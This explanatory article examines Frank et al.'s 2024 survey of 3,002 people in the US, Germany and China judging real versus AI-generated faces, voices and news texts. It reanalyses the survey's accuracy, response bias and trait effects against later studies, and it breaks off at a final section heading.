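# The Frank et al. (2024) survey of how well people in the US, Germany and China detect AI-generated images, audio and text

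## How the survey was carried out

In the summer of 2022, a German research team showed 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China a series of faces, voice recordings or short news texts and asked them whether a human or a machine had made each one. On average, participants labelled between 46% and 59% of the items correctly, depending on the country and the medium, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In all three countries, they mistook most of the machine-made items for human work. The researchers came from Ruhr University Bochum, the CISPA Helmholtz Center, TU Berlin and Leibniz University Hannover. They presented the findings in *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (Frank, Herbert et al., 2024) at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a major computer security conference, in May 2024.

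Generated media are images, recordings and texts that come from an AI model rather than a person or a camera. Security researchers care about the difference because convincing fakes can be used for fraud and propaganda. Frank and colleagues mention criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice to take $243,000 from a British company, and a fake video of Ukraine's president telling his forces to surrender. Much of the earlier research had gone into software that detects fakes automatically. In the CISPA press release *New results in AI research* (Koltermann, 2024), co-author Lea Schönherr says the team studied people instead because each new generation of models makes automatic detection harder, so a good deal ultimately depends on human judgment.

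Several groups had already tested how well people detect generated media, but mostly with a single medium, usually images, and with small samples or people who were easy to recruit. Another co-author, Jonas Ricker, therefore overstates the gap a little when he says in *New Findings from AI Research* (2024), a release from Bochum's cybersecurity research cluster CASA, that human perception of generated media had until then been a matter of speculation. In *More Real than Real* (2021), Lago, Pasquini and colleagues tested faces on 630 people invited through their own professional and personal contacts. The average age was 28, and 93% were from Europe. In *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (2021), Müller, Pizzi and Williams analysed the answers of 472 players of an online game, more than half of whom rated their own IT experience at four or five out of five. Each study tested only one medium,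 so neither could compare how well people detect fake faces and fake voices.

Frank and colleagues set out three research questions:

1. Can people identify state-of-the-art generated media?
2. Which demographic factors influence how accurately they do so?
3. Which cognitive factors influence it?

The researchers preregistered the study, publicly filing the design, sampling plan and analysis plan before collecting any data, so that readers can tell planned tests from ones thought of afterwards. In the preregistration, they also predicted that images would be the most convincing fakes, followed by audio and then text. The published analysis departs from the plan in one respect. Citing lack of space, the researchers ran their regressions only on right-or-wrong scores, not on the raw ratings as well.

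### The rating task

The survey ran online from June to September 2022. Kantar, a market research company, recruited the participants from its Lightspeed panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take surveys, and set quotas meant to make the sample match each country's population. Frank and colleagues chose the three countries because good generative models existed for their languages, because they could recruit a large enough sample in each, and because the cultures differ. Kantar gave the cost as €2.70 per completed survey and did not disclose how much of that the participants received.

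Participants first gave their age, education and gender and said how familiar they were with deepfakes, a common name for generated or manipulated media. The survey software randomly assigned each participant to one medium. The audio and text groups judged 15 real and 15 generated items, and the image group judged 16 of each, a number that divides evenly among two genders and four ethnic groups. The order of the items differed from person to person. Participants rated every item on a seven-point scale from −3 ("definitely non-human") to +3 ("definitely human"), with 0 for "unsure". Afterwards, they filled in questionnaires on trust, media literacy and other traits.

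Participants read in the instructions that they would judge both human-made and machine-made items, but not that the split was 50/50. Someone who expects fakes to be rare will tend to answer "human", and nothing in the task corrects that expectation. Lago and colleagues had also not told their participants the ratio. Müller and colleagues, by contrast, showed their players the right answer after every round, and the players improved for a few rounds before levelling off.

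Participants were randomly assigned to images, audio or text, which makes results for the three media comparable. Random assignment doesn't make the countries comparable, because Americans, Germans and Chinese heard different recordings and read different articles, each in their own language. A gap between German and American listeners may therefore come from the listeners or from the recordings. The image groups in all three countries saw the same portraits, which needed no translation. The audio results are also uncertain because most people in that group did not say what device they were listening on.

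### How the team made the items

The team generated the speech in two steps. First, Tacotron 2, a neural network that Shen, Pang and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions*, turned written text into a mel spectrogram, a chart of how strong each band of pitch is from one moment to the next. Then a model from Kong, Kim and Bae's *HiFi-GAN* (2020) turned the chart into a sound wave, producing 22,050 values for every second of sound. HiFi-GAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to generate sound that other networks, trained to distinguish its output from real recordings, will classify as real.

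Each language had its own speech models. The English models were trained on LJSpeech, about 24 hours of recordings of a single speaker, so American participants heard much the same voice whether a clip was real or generated. The Chinese models were trained on the Chinese Standard Mandarin Speech Corpus, and the German models on the HUI-Audio-Corpus-German, which Puchtler, Wirth and Peinl (2021) assembled from more than 326 hours of LibriVox audiobooks. Frank and colleagues drew 15 recordings at random and used the models to generate speech from the same texts. They drew 15 other recordings as the real items, so that nobody heard both a real and a generated version of the same sentence. According to Koltermann, the clips were excerpts from literature.

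**Faces.** Frank and colleagues took 16 pairs of portraits, each with one real and one generated face, from Nightingale and Farid's 2022 study, *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*. Nightingale and Farid had generated 400 faces with StyleGAN2, a GAN for images, in equal numbers of men and women and of Black, Caucasian, East Asian and South Asian faces. They kept only faces with a plain background and no obvious rendering flaws. To find a real match for each, they used another neural network to convert every face to a list of 4,096 numbers, then searched the 70,000 photographs in StyleGAN2's training data for those with the closest lists. They picked the best match by eye, comparing posture, expression and accessories such as glasses.

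The screening removed botched faces, which makes the image test harder than judging random StyleGAN2 faces. Earlier studies had already made it fairly clear how people would do. Nightingale and Farid's 315 paid respondents had labelled 48.2% of the faces correctly, and Lago and colleagues had found that people judged StyleGAN2 faces to be real 68% of the time and real photographs only 52% of the time. For images, Frank and colleagues added a larger and broader group of participants, but not more faces. Each person in Nightingale and Farid's experiment judged 128 faces from a set of 800, according to Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces*, compared with 32 in the 2022 survey. With only 16 fakes, one that is unusually good or bad can shift an average noticeably.

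The real news articles came from National Public Radio in the United States, Tagesschau in Germany and China Central Television. The team collected 30 per country, ten each from business, national and international news. To produce a fake, it gave GPT-3 Davinci, a large language model from OpenAI, two example articles, each with a title, summary and main text. It then supplied only the title and summary of another real article, and the model wrote the main text. The settings discouraged the model from repeating words so that it would not just copy the summary. English and German texts were about 90–100 words long, and Chinese texts were 130–140 characters. A script standardized spacing, punctuation and date formats without changing the meaning. The team generated up to five fakes per article and randomly selected 15, keeping their categories and lengths balanced with those of the real texts.

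Every fake paragraph was based on a real headline, so participants could not identify it by its topic. The generated example that Frank and colleagues print reports an earthquake off Fukushima and cites the Japanese broadcaster NHK on how many households lost power. Participants had to decide whether such a paragraph seemed to be written by a person, not whether its figures were right.

### What "state of the art" meant in 2022

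Frank and colleagues describe their models as state of the art, which is truer of some than of others. GPT-3 Davinci was the most advanced version of GPT-3. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, about two months after the fieldwork ended, so probably few participants had much practice reading machine-written prose.

By then, StyleGAN2 had a successor, StyleGAN3, which removed more of the telltale flaws, as the technology news site The Decoder had pointed out when Nightingale and Farid's study appeared. A bigger change came during the fieldwork, when diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 almost completely replaced GANs, as Frank and colleagues acknowledge. Diffusion models can produce pictures of nearly anything from a written prompt, whereas the survey used StyleGAN2 to produce portraits.

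The speech system was the furthest behind the state of the art. Tacotron 2 was more than four years old, though it was still among the hardest systems to detect in a game run by Müller and colleagues, where players answered about 50–60% correctly. But in May 2022, *NaturalSpeech* (Tan, Chen et al., 2022) reported a system whose output judges could not reliably rank below human recordings. The judges compared the two side by side on a scale from −3 to +3, and the average difference was 0.01 points. Three older systems that used HiFi-GAN for the final step, none of them with Tacotron 2, scored 0.23 to 0.30 points below the recordings. The test used LJSpeech, the same collection that Frank and colleagues used for English. Their survey therefore measured how well people detected the output of good, publicly available models of the time, but at least for speech, a better system already existed.

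### From ratings to scores

Two different percentages come out of a test like this, and people who cite the survey often run them together. **Overall accuracy** is the share of all items, real and generated, that a participant labels correctly. The **detection rate** is the share of the generated items alone that the participant labels as generated. Three imaginary participants who each judge 15 real and 15 generated clips show how far apart the two can be:

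| Participant | Real clips labelled real | Generated clips labelled generated | Overall accuracy | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards "human" | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 50% | 27% |
| Always answers "human" | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 50% | 0% |
| Leans towards "machine" | 4 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 50% | 73% |

The first row is very close to the average American in the audio group.

All three score 50%, which is the **chance level**, the overall accuracy to expect from guessing when half the items are generated. Someone who says "human" with probability *p* regardless of the item is right on a share *p* of the real items and 1 − *p* of the generated ones, which averages to one half whatever *p* is. The detection rate has no fixed chance level, because a guesser's detection rate is 1 − *p*. A person who flips a coin for each of 30 clips will get between 12 and 18 right about four times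 in five, so a single score of 40% or 60% is weak evidence of that person's ability.

Frank and colleagues do not fully explain how they scored ratings from −3 to +3 as right or wrong. When they report how often participants judged items to be human-made, they count ratings of +1, +2 and +3. For the accuracy scores, they refer to their section on data cleaning, which explains only which participants they excluded. It is therefore unclear how they scored a rating of 0 ("unsure") for accuracy. Lago and colleagues, who also used a seven-point scale, state that they never count the midpoint as correct and treat an unmoved slider as no answer.

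Judging by the published figures, Frank and colleagues either counted "unsure" answers as "not human", left them out of both the rating percentages and the accuracy figures, or received too few to make a difference. American listeners rated 73.67% of the real clips and 72.20% of the generated ones as human. If the other 27.80% of generated clips count as detected, overall accuracy is (73.67 + 27.80) / 2, or about 50.7%, close to the reported 50.57%. The same calculation gives a result within 0.4 percentage points of the reported accuracy for all nine combinations of country and medium. The analysis code, which is public on GitHub, should show which explanation is right. The true detection rates can't be higher than this calculation implies, because a participant who answers "unsure" has not detected anything.

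## How well people told real from generated media

Participants did slightly better than guessing with voices and news texts, and slightly worse than guessing with faces. The table covers the 2,609 people left after Frank and colleagues removed careless participants. An item counts as "rated human" if the participant gave it +1, +2 or +3.

| Medium and country | Overall accuracy | Real items rated human | Generated items rated human |
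|---|---|---|---|
| Audio, US | 50.57% | 73.67% | 72.20% |
| Audio, Germany | 59.15% | 76.91% | 58.93% |
| Audio, China | 51.73% | 58.14% | 54.93% |
| Images, US | 48.58% | 74.23% | 77.70% |
| Images, Germany | 45.90% | 70.86% | 78.64% |
| Images, China | 49.93% | 61.14% | 61.17% |
| Text, US | 51.50% | 72.70% | 70.28% |
| Text, Germany | 54.48% | 67.52% | 59.27% |
| Text, China | 52.45% | 67.88% | 62.75% |

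The average German in the audio group labelled about 18 of 30 clips correctly, compared with 15 expected from guessing. In the image group, the average German labelled between 14 and 15 of 32 faces correctly, compared with 16 expected from guessing. The percentages are safer to rely on than the average ratings Frank and colleagues also report on a scale from −3 to +3, because those ratings don't match the paper's table of differences between countries. For real audio, the average ratings are 1.60 in the United States and 0.99 in Germany, but the table lists the difference as 0.03.

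For overall accuracy, only the image figures are below 50%. All six audio and text figures are above it, and chance variation between samples doesn't explain most of the excess. If each country's participants were split about evenly among the three media, each figure has a standard error of 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points, and only American audio, of the six, is within two standard errors of 50%. Later papers often summarize these results in a single phrase. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) write in *Can You Trust What You See?* that participants often performed "at or below chance level" across images, audio and text, which is wrong for overall accuracy in audio and text.

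Across the nine combinations of country and media type, participants recognised between 21% (images in Germany) and 45% (audio in China) of the generated items.

The spread of individual scores fits Frank and colleagues' conclusion that most participants were guessing. If people flipped a coin for each of 30 items, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The actual standard deviations were between 9.4 and 11.8 points in eight of the nine groups, so those groups are unlikely to have included many skilled participants. The standard deviation was 14.0 points among German participants who judged audio, so some of them were probably much better than others.

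### Sensitivity and response bias

A low detection rate may reflect a habit of answering "human" rather than an inability to tell real from generated media. Frank and colleagues excluded anyone who gave every item the same rating, but milder versions of the habit remain in the data. People with real skill can also have a low detection rate if they are cautious. Someone who flags 30% of the fakes and never flags a real item has a lower detection rate than the German listeners, but an overall accuracy of 65%.

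Psychologists separate the two things with signal detection theory. It assumes that every item gives an impression of being more or less machine-like, and that the person answers "generated" whenever the impression passes some threshold. **Sensitivity** (d′) is the distance between the average impression from generated items and the average impression from real ones. **Response bias** (c) is the position of the threshold. Let *H* be the share of generated items that a person labels as generated, and *F* the share of real items that the person wrongly labels as generated. Then:

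- d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)
- c = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z turns a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A d′ of zero means the person can't tell the two kinds of item apart, and a negative d′ means they tend to mistake each for the other. A positive c means the person leans towards answering "human". Some researchers define the signs the other way.

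Two groups from the table show how this works:

| Group | *H* | *F* | z(*H*) | z(*F*) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German audio | 41.07% | 23.09% | −0.23 | −0.74 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| US images | 22.30% | 25.77% | −0.76 | −0.65 | −0.11 | 0.71 |

German listeners could somewhat distinguish real from generated audio. Americans couldn't distinguish real from generated portraits, and flagged real ones as generated slightly more often than generated ones. Both groups tended to answer "human", which explains much of their low detection rates. With the same sensitivity and no bias, the Germans would have detected about 60% of the generated recordings instead of 41%, and the Americans about 48% of the generated portraits instead of 22%. Overall accuracy would hardly have changed in either group.

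Frank and colleagues did not publish d′ or c, so these values are calculated from the pooled percentages. The calculation counts any "unsure" ratings as "generated", and pooling people with different leanings usually pulls d′ somewhat towards zero. Even so, there is a clear bias towards answering "real", because c is positive in all nine groups, from 0.16 for Chinese audio to 0.71 for American images. One explanation is truth-default theory, which holds that people take what they see and hear as genuine until something makes them suspicious. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) apply this theory to generated media in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*.

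### Why accuracy fell below 50% for faces

A group that scores reliably below 50% isn't just guessing, and must be noticing some difference between real and generated faces and misreading it. The German score (45.90%) clearly fits this description, and the American score (48.58%) probably does. The Chinese score (49.93%) is indistinguishable from guessing, so Frank and colleagues overstate their results when they write that participants in all three countries did worse than chance.

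The portraits came from Nightingale and Farid's collection. *AI Hyperrealism* (Miller, Steward and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the answers from the original experiment. Participants had judged 69.5% of the generated White faces to be human, but only 52.2% of the real White ones. For the other faces, the two figures were about the same (50.5% and 51.3%). Sensitivity for White faces was −0.59. Miller and colleagues call the effect for White faces hyperrealism, and they got nearly the same result when they showed those faces to 124 new participants, all White Americans (65.9% against 51.1%).

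White faces made up a quarter of the portraits in the 2022 survey. Weighting the percentages from the reanalysis in that proportion gives an overall accuracy of 48.1%, close to the American participants' 48.58%. The few White faces could therefore account for the whole American shortfall, but this is a guess because Frank and colleagues do not report accuracy by the ethnicity of the face.

Miller and colleagues attribute hyperrealism to how typical the faces look. About 69% of the photographs used to train StyleGAN2 showed White people, and a generator tends to reproduce the most common features of its training data, so StyleGAN2's White faces look close to average. People find such faces familiar and well proportioned, and take these qualities as signs that the faces are real.

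An experiment with faces from StyleGAN3, the successor model, suggests that the result is not just a by-product of people's leaning towards "human". Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, first showed single faces to people of ordinary ability, who recognised about 30% of the fakes and had a sensitivity of just under −0.5. They then showed other participants a real and a generated face side by side and asked which one was not real. A general leaning towards "human" can't affect this choice, because every pair contains exactly one fake. Participants still picked the generated face only 42% of the time. After about five minutes of training, which pointed out typical flaws and gave feedback, a new group picked it 48% of the time, which is not significantly different from chance.

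*Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) limits how far this finding extends, because it found that American students had a faint ability to tell real faces from generated ones. The 2,203 students correctly judged 67% of the real faces and 31% of the StyleGAN2 fakes, or 49% overall, which is very close to the survey's image results. But they had rated each face from 1 to 10, and in the full ratings a randomly chosen real face scored higher than a randomly chosen fake about 53% of the time.

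Ivory and colleagues found no hyperrealism with faces from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, and their participants classified 65% of the faces correctly. They also cast doubt on the idea that typicality causes hyperrealism. Their participants thought the real faces would stand out less in a crowd than the generated ones, and they cite other recent research in which averageness did not reliably predict how real a generated face looked. Hyperrealism is fairly well established for GAN portraits, particularly those of White faces, but its cause is unsettled. Voice clones were not yet hyperrealistic in 2025, according to *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*.

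### German audio and the failed prediction

Frank and colleagues suspect that German listeners did better because the generated German clips were worse. They describe these clips as noisier and more "robotic" than those in the other languages, but call this evidence anecdotal and say they can't determine the cause from their data. They think a survey error is unlikely because the instructions were almost identical for all three media and an error would have shown up elsewhere. The percentages are consistent with poor clips, since German listeners did not simply rate most recordings as generated. They rated 76.91% of the real recordings as human, the highest share for real items in any group.

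A British experiment shows how much detection depends on the particular clips. For *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) used the same English and Mandarin collections of recordings as the survey, but generated their fakes with a different model, VITS. Listeners who heard one clip at a time correctly identified 73% of the fakes and 68% of the real clips, with no difference between the languages. In the survey, Americans and Chinese were right about 51% of the time. The conditions may also have contributed. Listeners could replay the clips freely, the better-scoring half earned a £1 bonus, and about half had heard five labelled fakes beforehand, although this helped only slightly. Mai and colleagues also generated only sentences that the model had not seen in training, because it might reproduce familiar ones too perfectly. Frank and colleagues don't make clear whether their sentences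 were new to the models.

The strong German audio result also upset the preregistered prediction that text would be the least convincing. Frank and colleagues conclude that audio was in fact the least convincing, and offer two reasons:

- The speech model had to reproduce an exact text with believable pitch and rhythm, while the language model could continue a headline in many equally good ways.
- GPT-3 was far larger than the speech model and had learned from far more data.

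Both reasons are plausible, but there is less to explain if we look at overall accuracy. In the United States and China, accuracy was lowest for images, then audio, then text, as predicted, and only Germany departed from this order. The gaps between audio and text in the other two countries were under one percentage point, too small to establish any order. Frank and colleagues also report a regression model in which audio fakes remain slightly easier to recognise than generated text even without the German clips. However, that model includes only generated items, and Chinese listeners were more inclined to doubt any clip, real or fake, which raises the audio figure.

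### What the country comparison can show

Images allow the cleanest comparison because the faces were identical in all three countries. Germans were less accurate than Americans and Chinese, and both differences were statistically significant. Americans and Chinese did not differ significantly from each other. The German result must therefore be related to the respondents, but not necessarily to their nationality, since the samples also differed in age and education. People's experience with faces of their own ethnicity is another possible factor, but Gray and colleagues found that participants of any ethnicity were generally better at spotting generated faces that were non-White.

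The countries differed more clearly in how readily people answered "human". Chinese participants gave that answer for 61% of both real and generated faces, while Americans gave it for 74% of real faces and 78% of generated ones. In signal detection terms, Chinese participants had a sensitivity of zero and a bias of 0.28, compared with −0.11 and 0.71 for Americans. Some of this gap may come from how people used the scale. If Chinese participants chose "unsure" more often, their share of "human" ratings would fall even if they were no more suspicious than Americans.

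Chinese listeners recognised 45% of the fake audio clips and Americans only 28%, but Chinese listeners also rejected 42% of the real recordings, compared with 26% among Americans. These differences largely cancelled out, so overall accuracy in the two countries was within about one point. Frank and colleagues call such results mirror images. To compare two countries, they drew 20,000 pairs of values from their regression estimates and counted how often each country came out ahead. China came out ahead of Germany in 95% of the pairs for generated faces, while Germany came out ahead in 83% for real faces.

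Participants in each country judged different voices and texts, which weakens some of Frank and colleagues' conclusions. They take the similar American and Chinese scores as a sign that generated English is not as far ahead of other languages as machine learning researchers tend to believe. But the scores would also be similar if the English fakes were better and American participants were better at spotting fakes. They also suggest that German texts were easier to spot because GPT-3 had seen less German. But Chinese participants did worse with text than Germans did, even though Chinese made up only 0.16% of the documents in GPT-3's original training data, compared with 93.69% for English.

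### How the task differs from everyday life

Participants were told that some items were machine-made, which should make them more suspicious and raise the detection rate. People who see fakes online rarely get such a warning, so Frank and colleagues speculate that people would do worse in real life.

*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence that people detect fewer fakes when they aren't asked to look for them. In one of its five experiments, 200 participants read, heard or watched real and fabricated speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump and were asked only what came to mind. They voiced suspicion about 13% of the generated audio clips and 9% of the real ones. For video with sound, the figures were 32% and 6%. When the researchers asked other participants directly whether speeches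 from the same set were fabricated, they answered correctly for 65% of the audio clips and 74% of the videos. The two measures are not quite comparable, since a person may have doubts and not mention them. Participants who were warned by seeing an obvious deepfake at the start were also 6 percentage points more likely to suspect the real speeches, so warnings should raise detection rates more reliably than overall accuracy.

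The missing context could have raised or lowered participants' accuracy. Survey participants heard strangers and read paragraphs without a source, so they couldn't compare a voice with one they remembered or look up a story. Detection seems easier when the speaker is well known, at least when people can also watch them. In the first experiment of Groh and colleagues, participants correctly judged 86% of the videos with sound but only 57% of the transcripts. Voice actors had supplied the fake voices in those videos. Context can also help a fraudster. Mai and colleagues describe a bank manager in Hong Kong who transferred $400,000 after a call from someone who sounded like a company director he had spoken to before.

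Half of the items in the survey were fake, probably far more than most participants expected. Only one of these studies directly tested how the proportion of fakes affects answers. Groh and colleagues showed 1,006 participants 20 speeches each, of which either 20% or 80% were fabricated, without telling them the proportion. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups, but participants who saw mostly fakes did 6 percentage points worse on the fabricated speeches and 7 points better on the real ones. Perhaps people divide their answers between "real" and "fake" whatever the mix. Even 20% may be well above what people usually encounter, so the experiment is weak evidence of how they would do when fakes are very rare.

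Rarity also matters even if people judge each item as they did in the survey. Suppose one clip in a hundred is generated. An American listener who labels 74% of real clips and 28% of generated ones correctly would be right about 73% of the time, because nearly all the clips are real. But only about 1.1% of the clips this listener flags as fake would be generated, hardly more than the 1% among all clips.

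## Age, education, media literacy and other traits

Almost every trait that Frank and colleagues measured was associated with a tendency to favor one answer, "human" or "machine", but hardly any with a better ability to tell the two apart.

### How the regression works

Frank and colleagues counted how many items each participant labelled correctly and treated the count as a series of tosses of a weighted coin (a binomial distribution). They then estimated how the weight of the coin, *p*, varied from person to person. They did this separately for real and generated items, so each trait has two results per medium. The equation is:

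ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = country + education + age + time per item + β × trait

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer. It is 0 when *p* is 50%, about 1.1 at 75% and about −1.1 at 25%. The coefficient β is how much one more unit of the trait adds to the log-odds. A coefficient of 0.1 changes *p* by at most 2.5 percentage points, and by less when *p* is far from 50%.

For trust, holistic thinking and media literacy, one unit is one standard deviation. Frank and colleagues treated cognitive reflection, familiarity with deepfakes and political values as ordered categories. In the textbook method they cite, β measures the full change from the lowest category to the highest, so these coefficients aren't directly comparable with the others.

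The model is multilevel, so each country has its own estimates, but these also use data from the other two countries. This "partial pooling" pulls estimates for small groups towards the average, so a handful of unusual people can't produce an extreme result. The estimate for each age group also uses data from neighbouring age groups. The model is Bayesian too, so it gives a range of plausible values for each coefficient β. If the model is right, β has an 89% probability of lying inside the 89% interval (the choice of 89% is arbitrary).

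Frank and colleagues entered each trait in a separate regression, because adding several at once can hide real relationships or create false ones. But traits are often correlated, and if trusting people also rate their media skills highly, separate regressions can't show which of the two matters. The results also don't establish causation, since researchers can't randomly assign people to be trusting. Participants answered most of the trait questions after rating the items, so the task may have influenced their answers.

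Frank and colleagues estimated 54 trait coefficients without correcting for testing so many. They argue that multilevel Bayesian models avoid the problem, but their model pools estimates across countries and demographic groups, not across trait coefficients, so a few of the weaker coefficients may be due to chance.

### Age and education

Age made a clear difference in only one of the nine groups, Germans who judged audio. Their predicted accuracy fell from 68.58% in the youngest age group to 50.99% in the oldest. The drop was much smaller for Germans who judged images (47.23% to 44.15%) and Chinese participants who judged text (53.28% to 50.50%). Better-educated Germans did slightly better with audio, but the estimates for different education levels overlapped. The best model for text did not include education. Some groups were too small to learn much from. Across all three media, only 23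 Chinese participants were 65 or older, and only 27 Americans had a low level of education. The model did not include gender.

Frank and colleagues conclude that demographic differences matter when fakes are poor and disappear once fakes are good enough. This is partly true by definition, because if everyone guesses, everyone's expected accuracy is 50% and no trait can predict who will do better. The more interesting claim is that age differences shrink as fakes improve, but the survey's evidence for this is weak because it comes from a single group. Older Germans may also have done worse with audio because of hearing loss, which Frank and colleagues didn't measure.

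*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) provides a more direct test because its participants judged fakes from two generators of different quality. Between August 2025 and January 2026, 1,664 volunteers aged 20 to 69 each judged ten real photographs and ten generated portraits, half from ChatGPT-4o and half from Google's Imagen 3. Mean accuracy was 85.2%. Accuracy fell by 0.607 percentage points per year of age among people on mobile phones and by 0.230 points among people on computers. Across the full age range, that is about 30 points on phones and 11 on computers.

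Phone users recognised 80% of the ChatGPT-4o portraits and 88% of the Imagen 3 portraits. The age gap in this experiment was wider for the better fakes, as accuracy fell by 0.756 points per year of age for the ChatGPT-4o portraits and 0.479 for the Imagen 3 portraits. Frank and colleagues could still be right about fakes that nobody can detect, since 80% is far above chance. Because nearly everyone detects crude fakes and nobody detects perfect ones, people probably differ most on moderately difficult fakes.

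Kim and Kim's participants found the test through online communities and social media, so they don't represent their age groups. Few older people took it on a computer, and the gap between devices may reflect who uses them as well as screen size. Among phone users, women in their sixties scored 16 points below men of the same age, but there was no such gap among people under 50 or among computer users. Still, an experiment in *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), a review of 30 recent studies, also found an age effect. Among 104 adults who judged images of landscapes, buildings and interiors, older participants were less likely to detect the generated ones, while education, gender and use of AI tools made no significant difference.

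### Trust, reflection and other traits

The table gives each trait's coefficients, first for real items and then for generated ones. A positive coefficient means that people who score higher on the trait label more of those items correctly.

| Trait | Audio (real / generated) | Images (real / generated) | Text (real / generated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised trust | 0.16 / −0.11 | 0.11 / −0.11 | 0.09 / −0.10 |
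| Cognitive reflection | −0.14 / 0.17 | −0.22 / 0.17 | −0.09 / 0.16 |
| Familiarity with deepfakes | 0.85 / −0.68 | −0.36 / 0.22 | −0.30 / 0.18 |
| Media literacy: critical prosuming | 0.09 / −0.19 | 0.08 / −0.08 | 0.13 / −0.10 |
| Media literacy: functional consuming | −0.07 / 0.03 | 0.22 / −0.23 | −0.03 / 0.03 |
| Media literacy: critical consuming | 0.05 / 0.02 | −0.14 / 0.04 | 0.10 / −0.11 |
| Media literacy: functional prosuming | −0.02 / 0.02 | −0.04 / 0.07 | −0.02 / −0.02 |
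| Materialist values | 0.02 / −0.11 | −0.41 / 0.26 | 0.08 / −0.15 |
| Holistic thinking | −0.04 / 0.05 | −0.05 / 0.00 | 0.04 / −0.04 |

In 24 of the 27 pairs, the two numbers have opposite signs, meaning that a trait that helps people judge real items makes them worse at judging generated ones, or vice versa. We would expect this if the traits mainly affect response bias.

**Trust.** Participants with more generalised trust, meaning trust in people and institutions at large, were better at recognising real items and worse at recognising generated ones in all three media. American participants correctly labelled 74.2% of the real faces and 22.3% of the generated ones. For someone one standard deviation more trusting than average, the coefficients of +0.11 and −0.11 change these figures to about 76.3% and 20.5%, and overall accuracy goes from 48.3% to 48.4%. Trusting people say "human" more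 often but are no better or worse at telling the faces apart. In signal detection terms, the bias towards "human" rises from 0.71 to 0.77 and sensitivity stays at −0.11.

**Cognitive reflection.** The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. The best known asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5. Frank and colleagues expected high scorers to be better at spotting fakes because they examine each item more deliberately. High scorers did recognise more fakes, but they also judged more real items to be fake. The test comes closest to predicting higher overall accuracy for text. Even there, if the coefficients cover the full range of scores, an American who solved all three puzzles would be less than one percentage point more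 accurate overall than one who solved none.

**Familiarity with deepfakes.** Participants who said they knew more about deepfakes were more suspicious of images and text but less suspicious of audio. Frank and colleagues list familiarity among the traits that influence people's decisions in all three media, which is correct only in the sense that its coefficients are never close to zero. Because the direction changes between media, familiarity can't be used to predict how a person would respond to a new one. The audio coefficients are also much larger than any others in the table and have wide intervals (0.48 to 1.53 for real clips), so they may reflect the model more than the listeners.

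**Media literacy.** The questionnaire has four parts, which Koc and Barut developed in *Development and validation of New Media Literacy Scale (NMLS) for university students* (2016) with 1,226 students in Turkey:

- *Functional consuming* is having the technical skills to use media.
- *Critical consuming* is recognising that media messages are subjective.
- *Functional prosuming* is having the technical skills to create media.
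- *Critical prosuming* is being able to analyse one's own creations critically.

None of the four media literacy measures was associated with greater overall skill across the media. People who rated themselves highly on critical prosuming were more inclined to answer "human" for images, audio and text, much like trusting people. Those who rated themselves highly on functional consuming were also more inclined to answer "human" for images but, if anything, less inclined to for audio and text. Critical consuming, which sounds most like the ability to spot a fake, was associated with more suspicion of images and less suspicion of text. Functional prosuming was barely related to the answers.

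Frank and colleagues measured political values with the Inglehart index and treated its "materialist" end as conservative. People with more materialist values were worse at recognising generated audio and text, but better at recognising generated images. They were also worse at recognising real images. In their discussion, Frank and colleagues write that these participants were worse at identifying generated images, which contradicts their table.

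Holistic thinking means paying attention to an object's surroundings and relationships rather than to the object alone. Germans had the highest average score (4.97 out of 7), ahead of the Chinese (4.89) and Americans (4.73). The researchers had expected the Chinese to score highest, because psychologists associate holistic thinking with East Asian cultures. The coefficients for holistic thinking were all 0.05 or smaller.

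### Why strong predictors of accuracy were unlikely

In eight of the nine groups, scores varied little more than guessing would produce, which left few differences in skill for any trait to predict. Among Americans who judged text, chance can account for roughly 80–95% of the variance in scores, depending on how strongly people tended to answer "human". Even a trait that tracked real skill perfectly could explain only the remaining 5–20%. In the German audio group, the one group where age clearly mattered, chance accounts for only about 40% of the variance.

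Frank and colleagues suggest that the influence of personal traits "collapses" when people are mainly guessing. This describes overall accuracy well, but not people's answers, which evidently differ in how readily they say "human". Trust and cognitive reflection predict some of that difference. This shows up in the regressions because they treated real and generated items separately.

Pehlivanoglu and colleagues provide stronger evidence that traits don't predict how well people tell real faces from StyleGAN2 fakes. Their students each judged 200 faces, so chance affected their scores much less than it would have with 32. The researchers measured cognitive reflection, enjoyment of thinking, mood, awareness of bodily sensations, digital literacy and mastery of technology. Together with age, gender and the set of faces, these explained only 1% of the variation in how well the students did,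 and none was a significant predictor.

The same researchers then showed 70 videos to 1,901 other students, who found the fakes easier to detect. A randomly chosen real video received a higher rating than a randomly chosen fake 67% of the time, compared with 53% for faces. This time, students did better if they scored higher on cognitive reflection, used technology more confidently or were in a less positive mood. Together, all the measured factors explained about 10% of the variation, and each of these three contributed very little. This fits the idea that traits start to matter once people can detect something. It may also explain why *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) lists analytical thinking among the factors that influence detection, since the 40 studies it reviews used fakes of very different quality.

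### People who are consistently better

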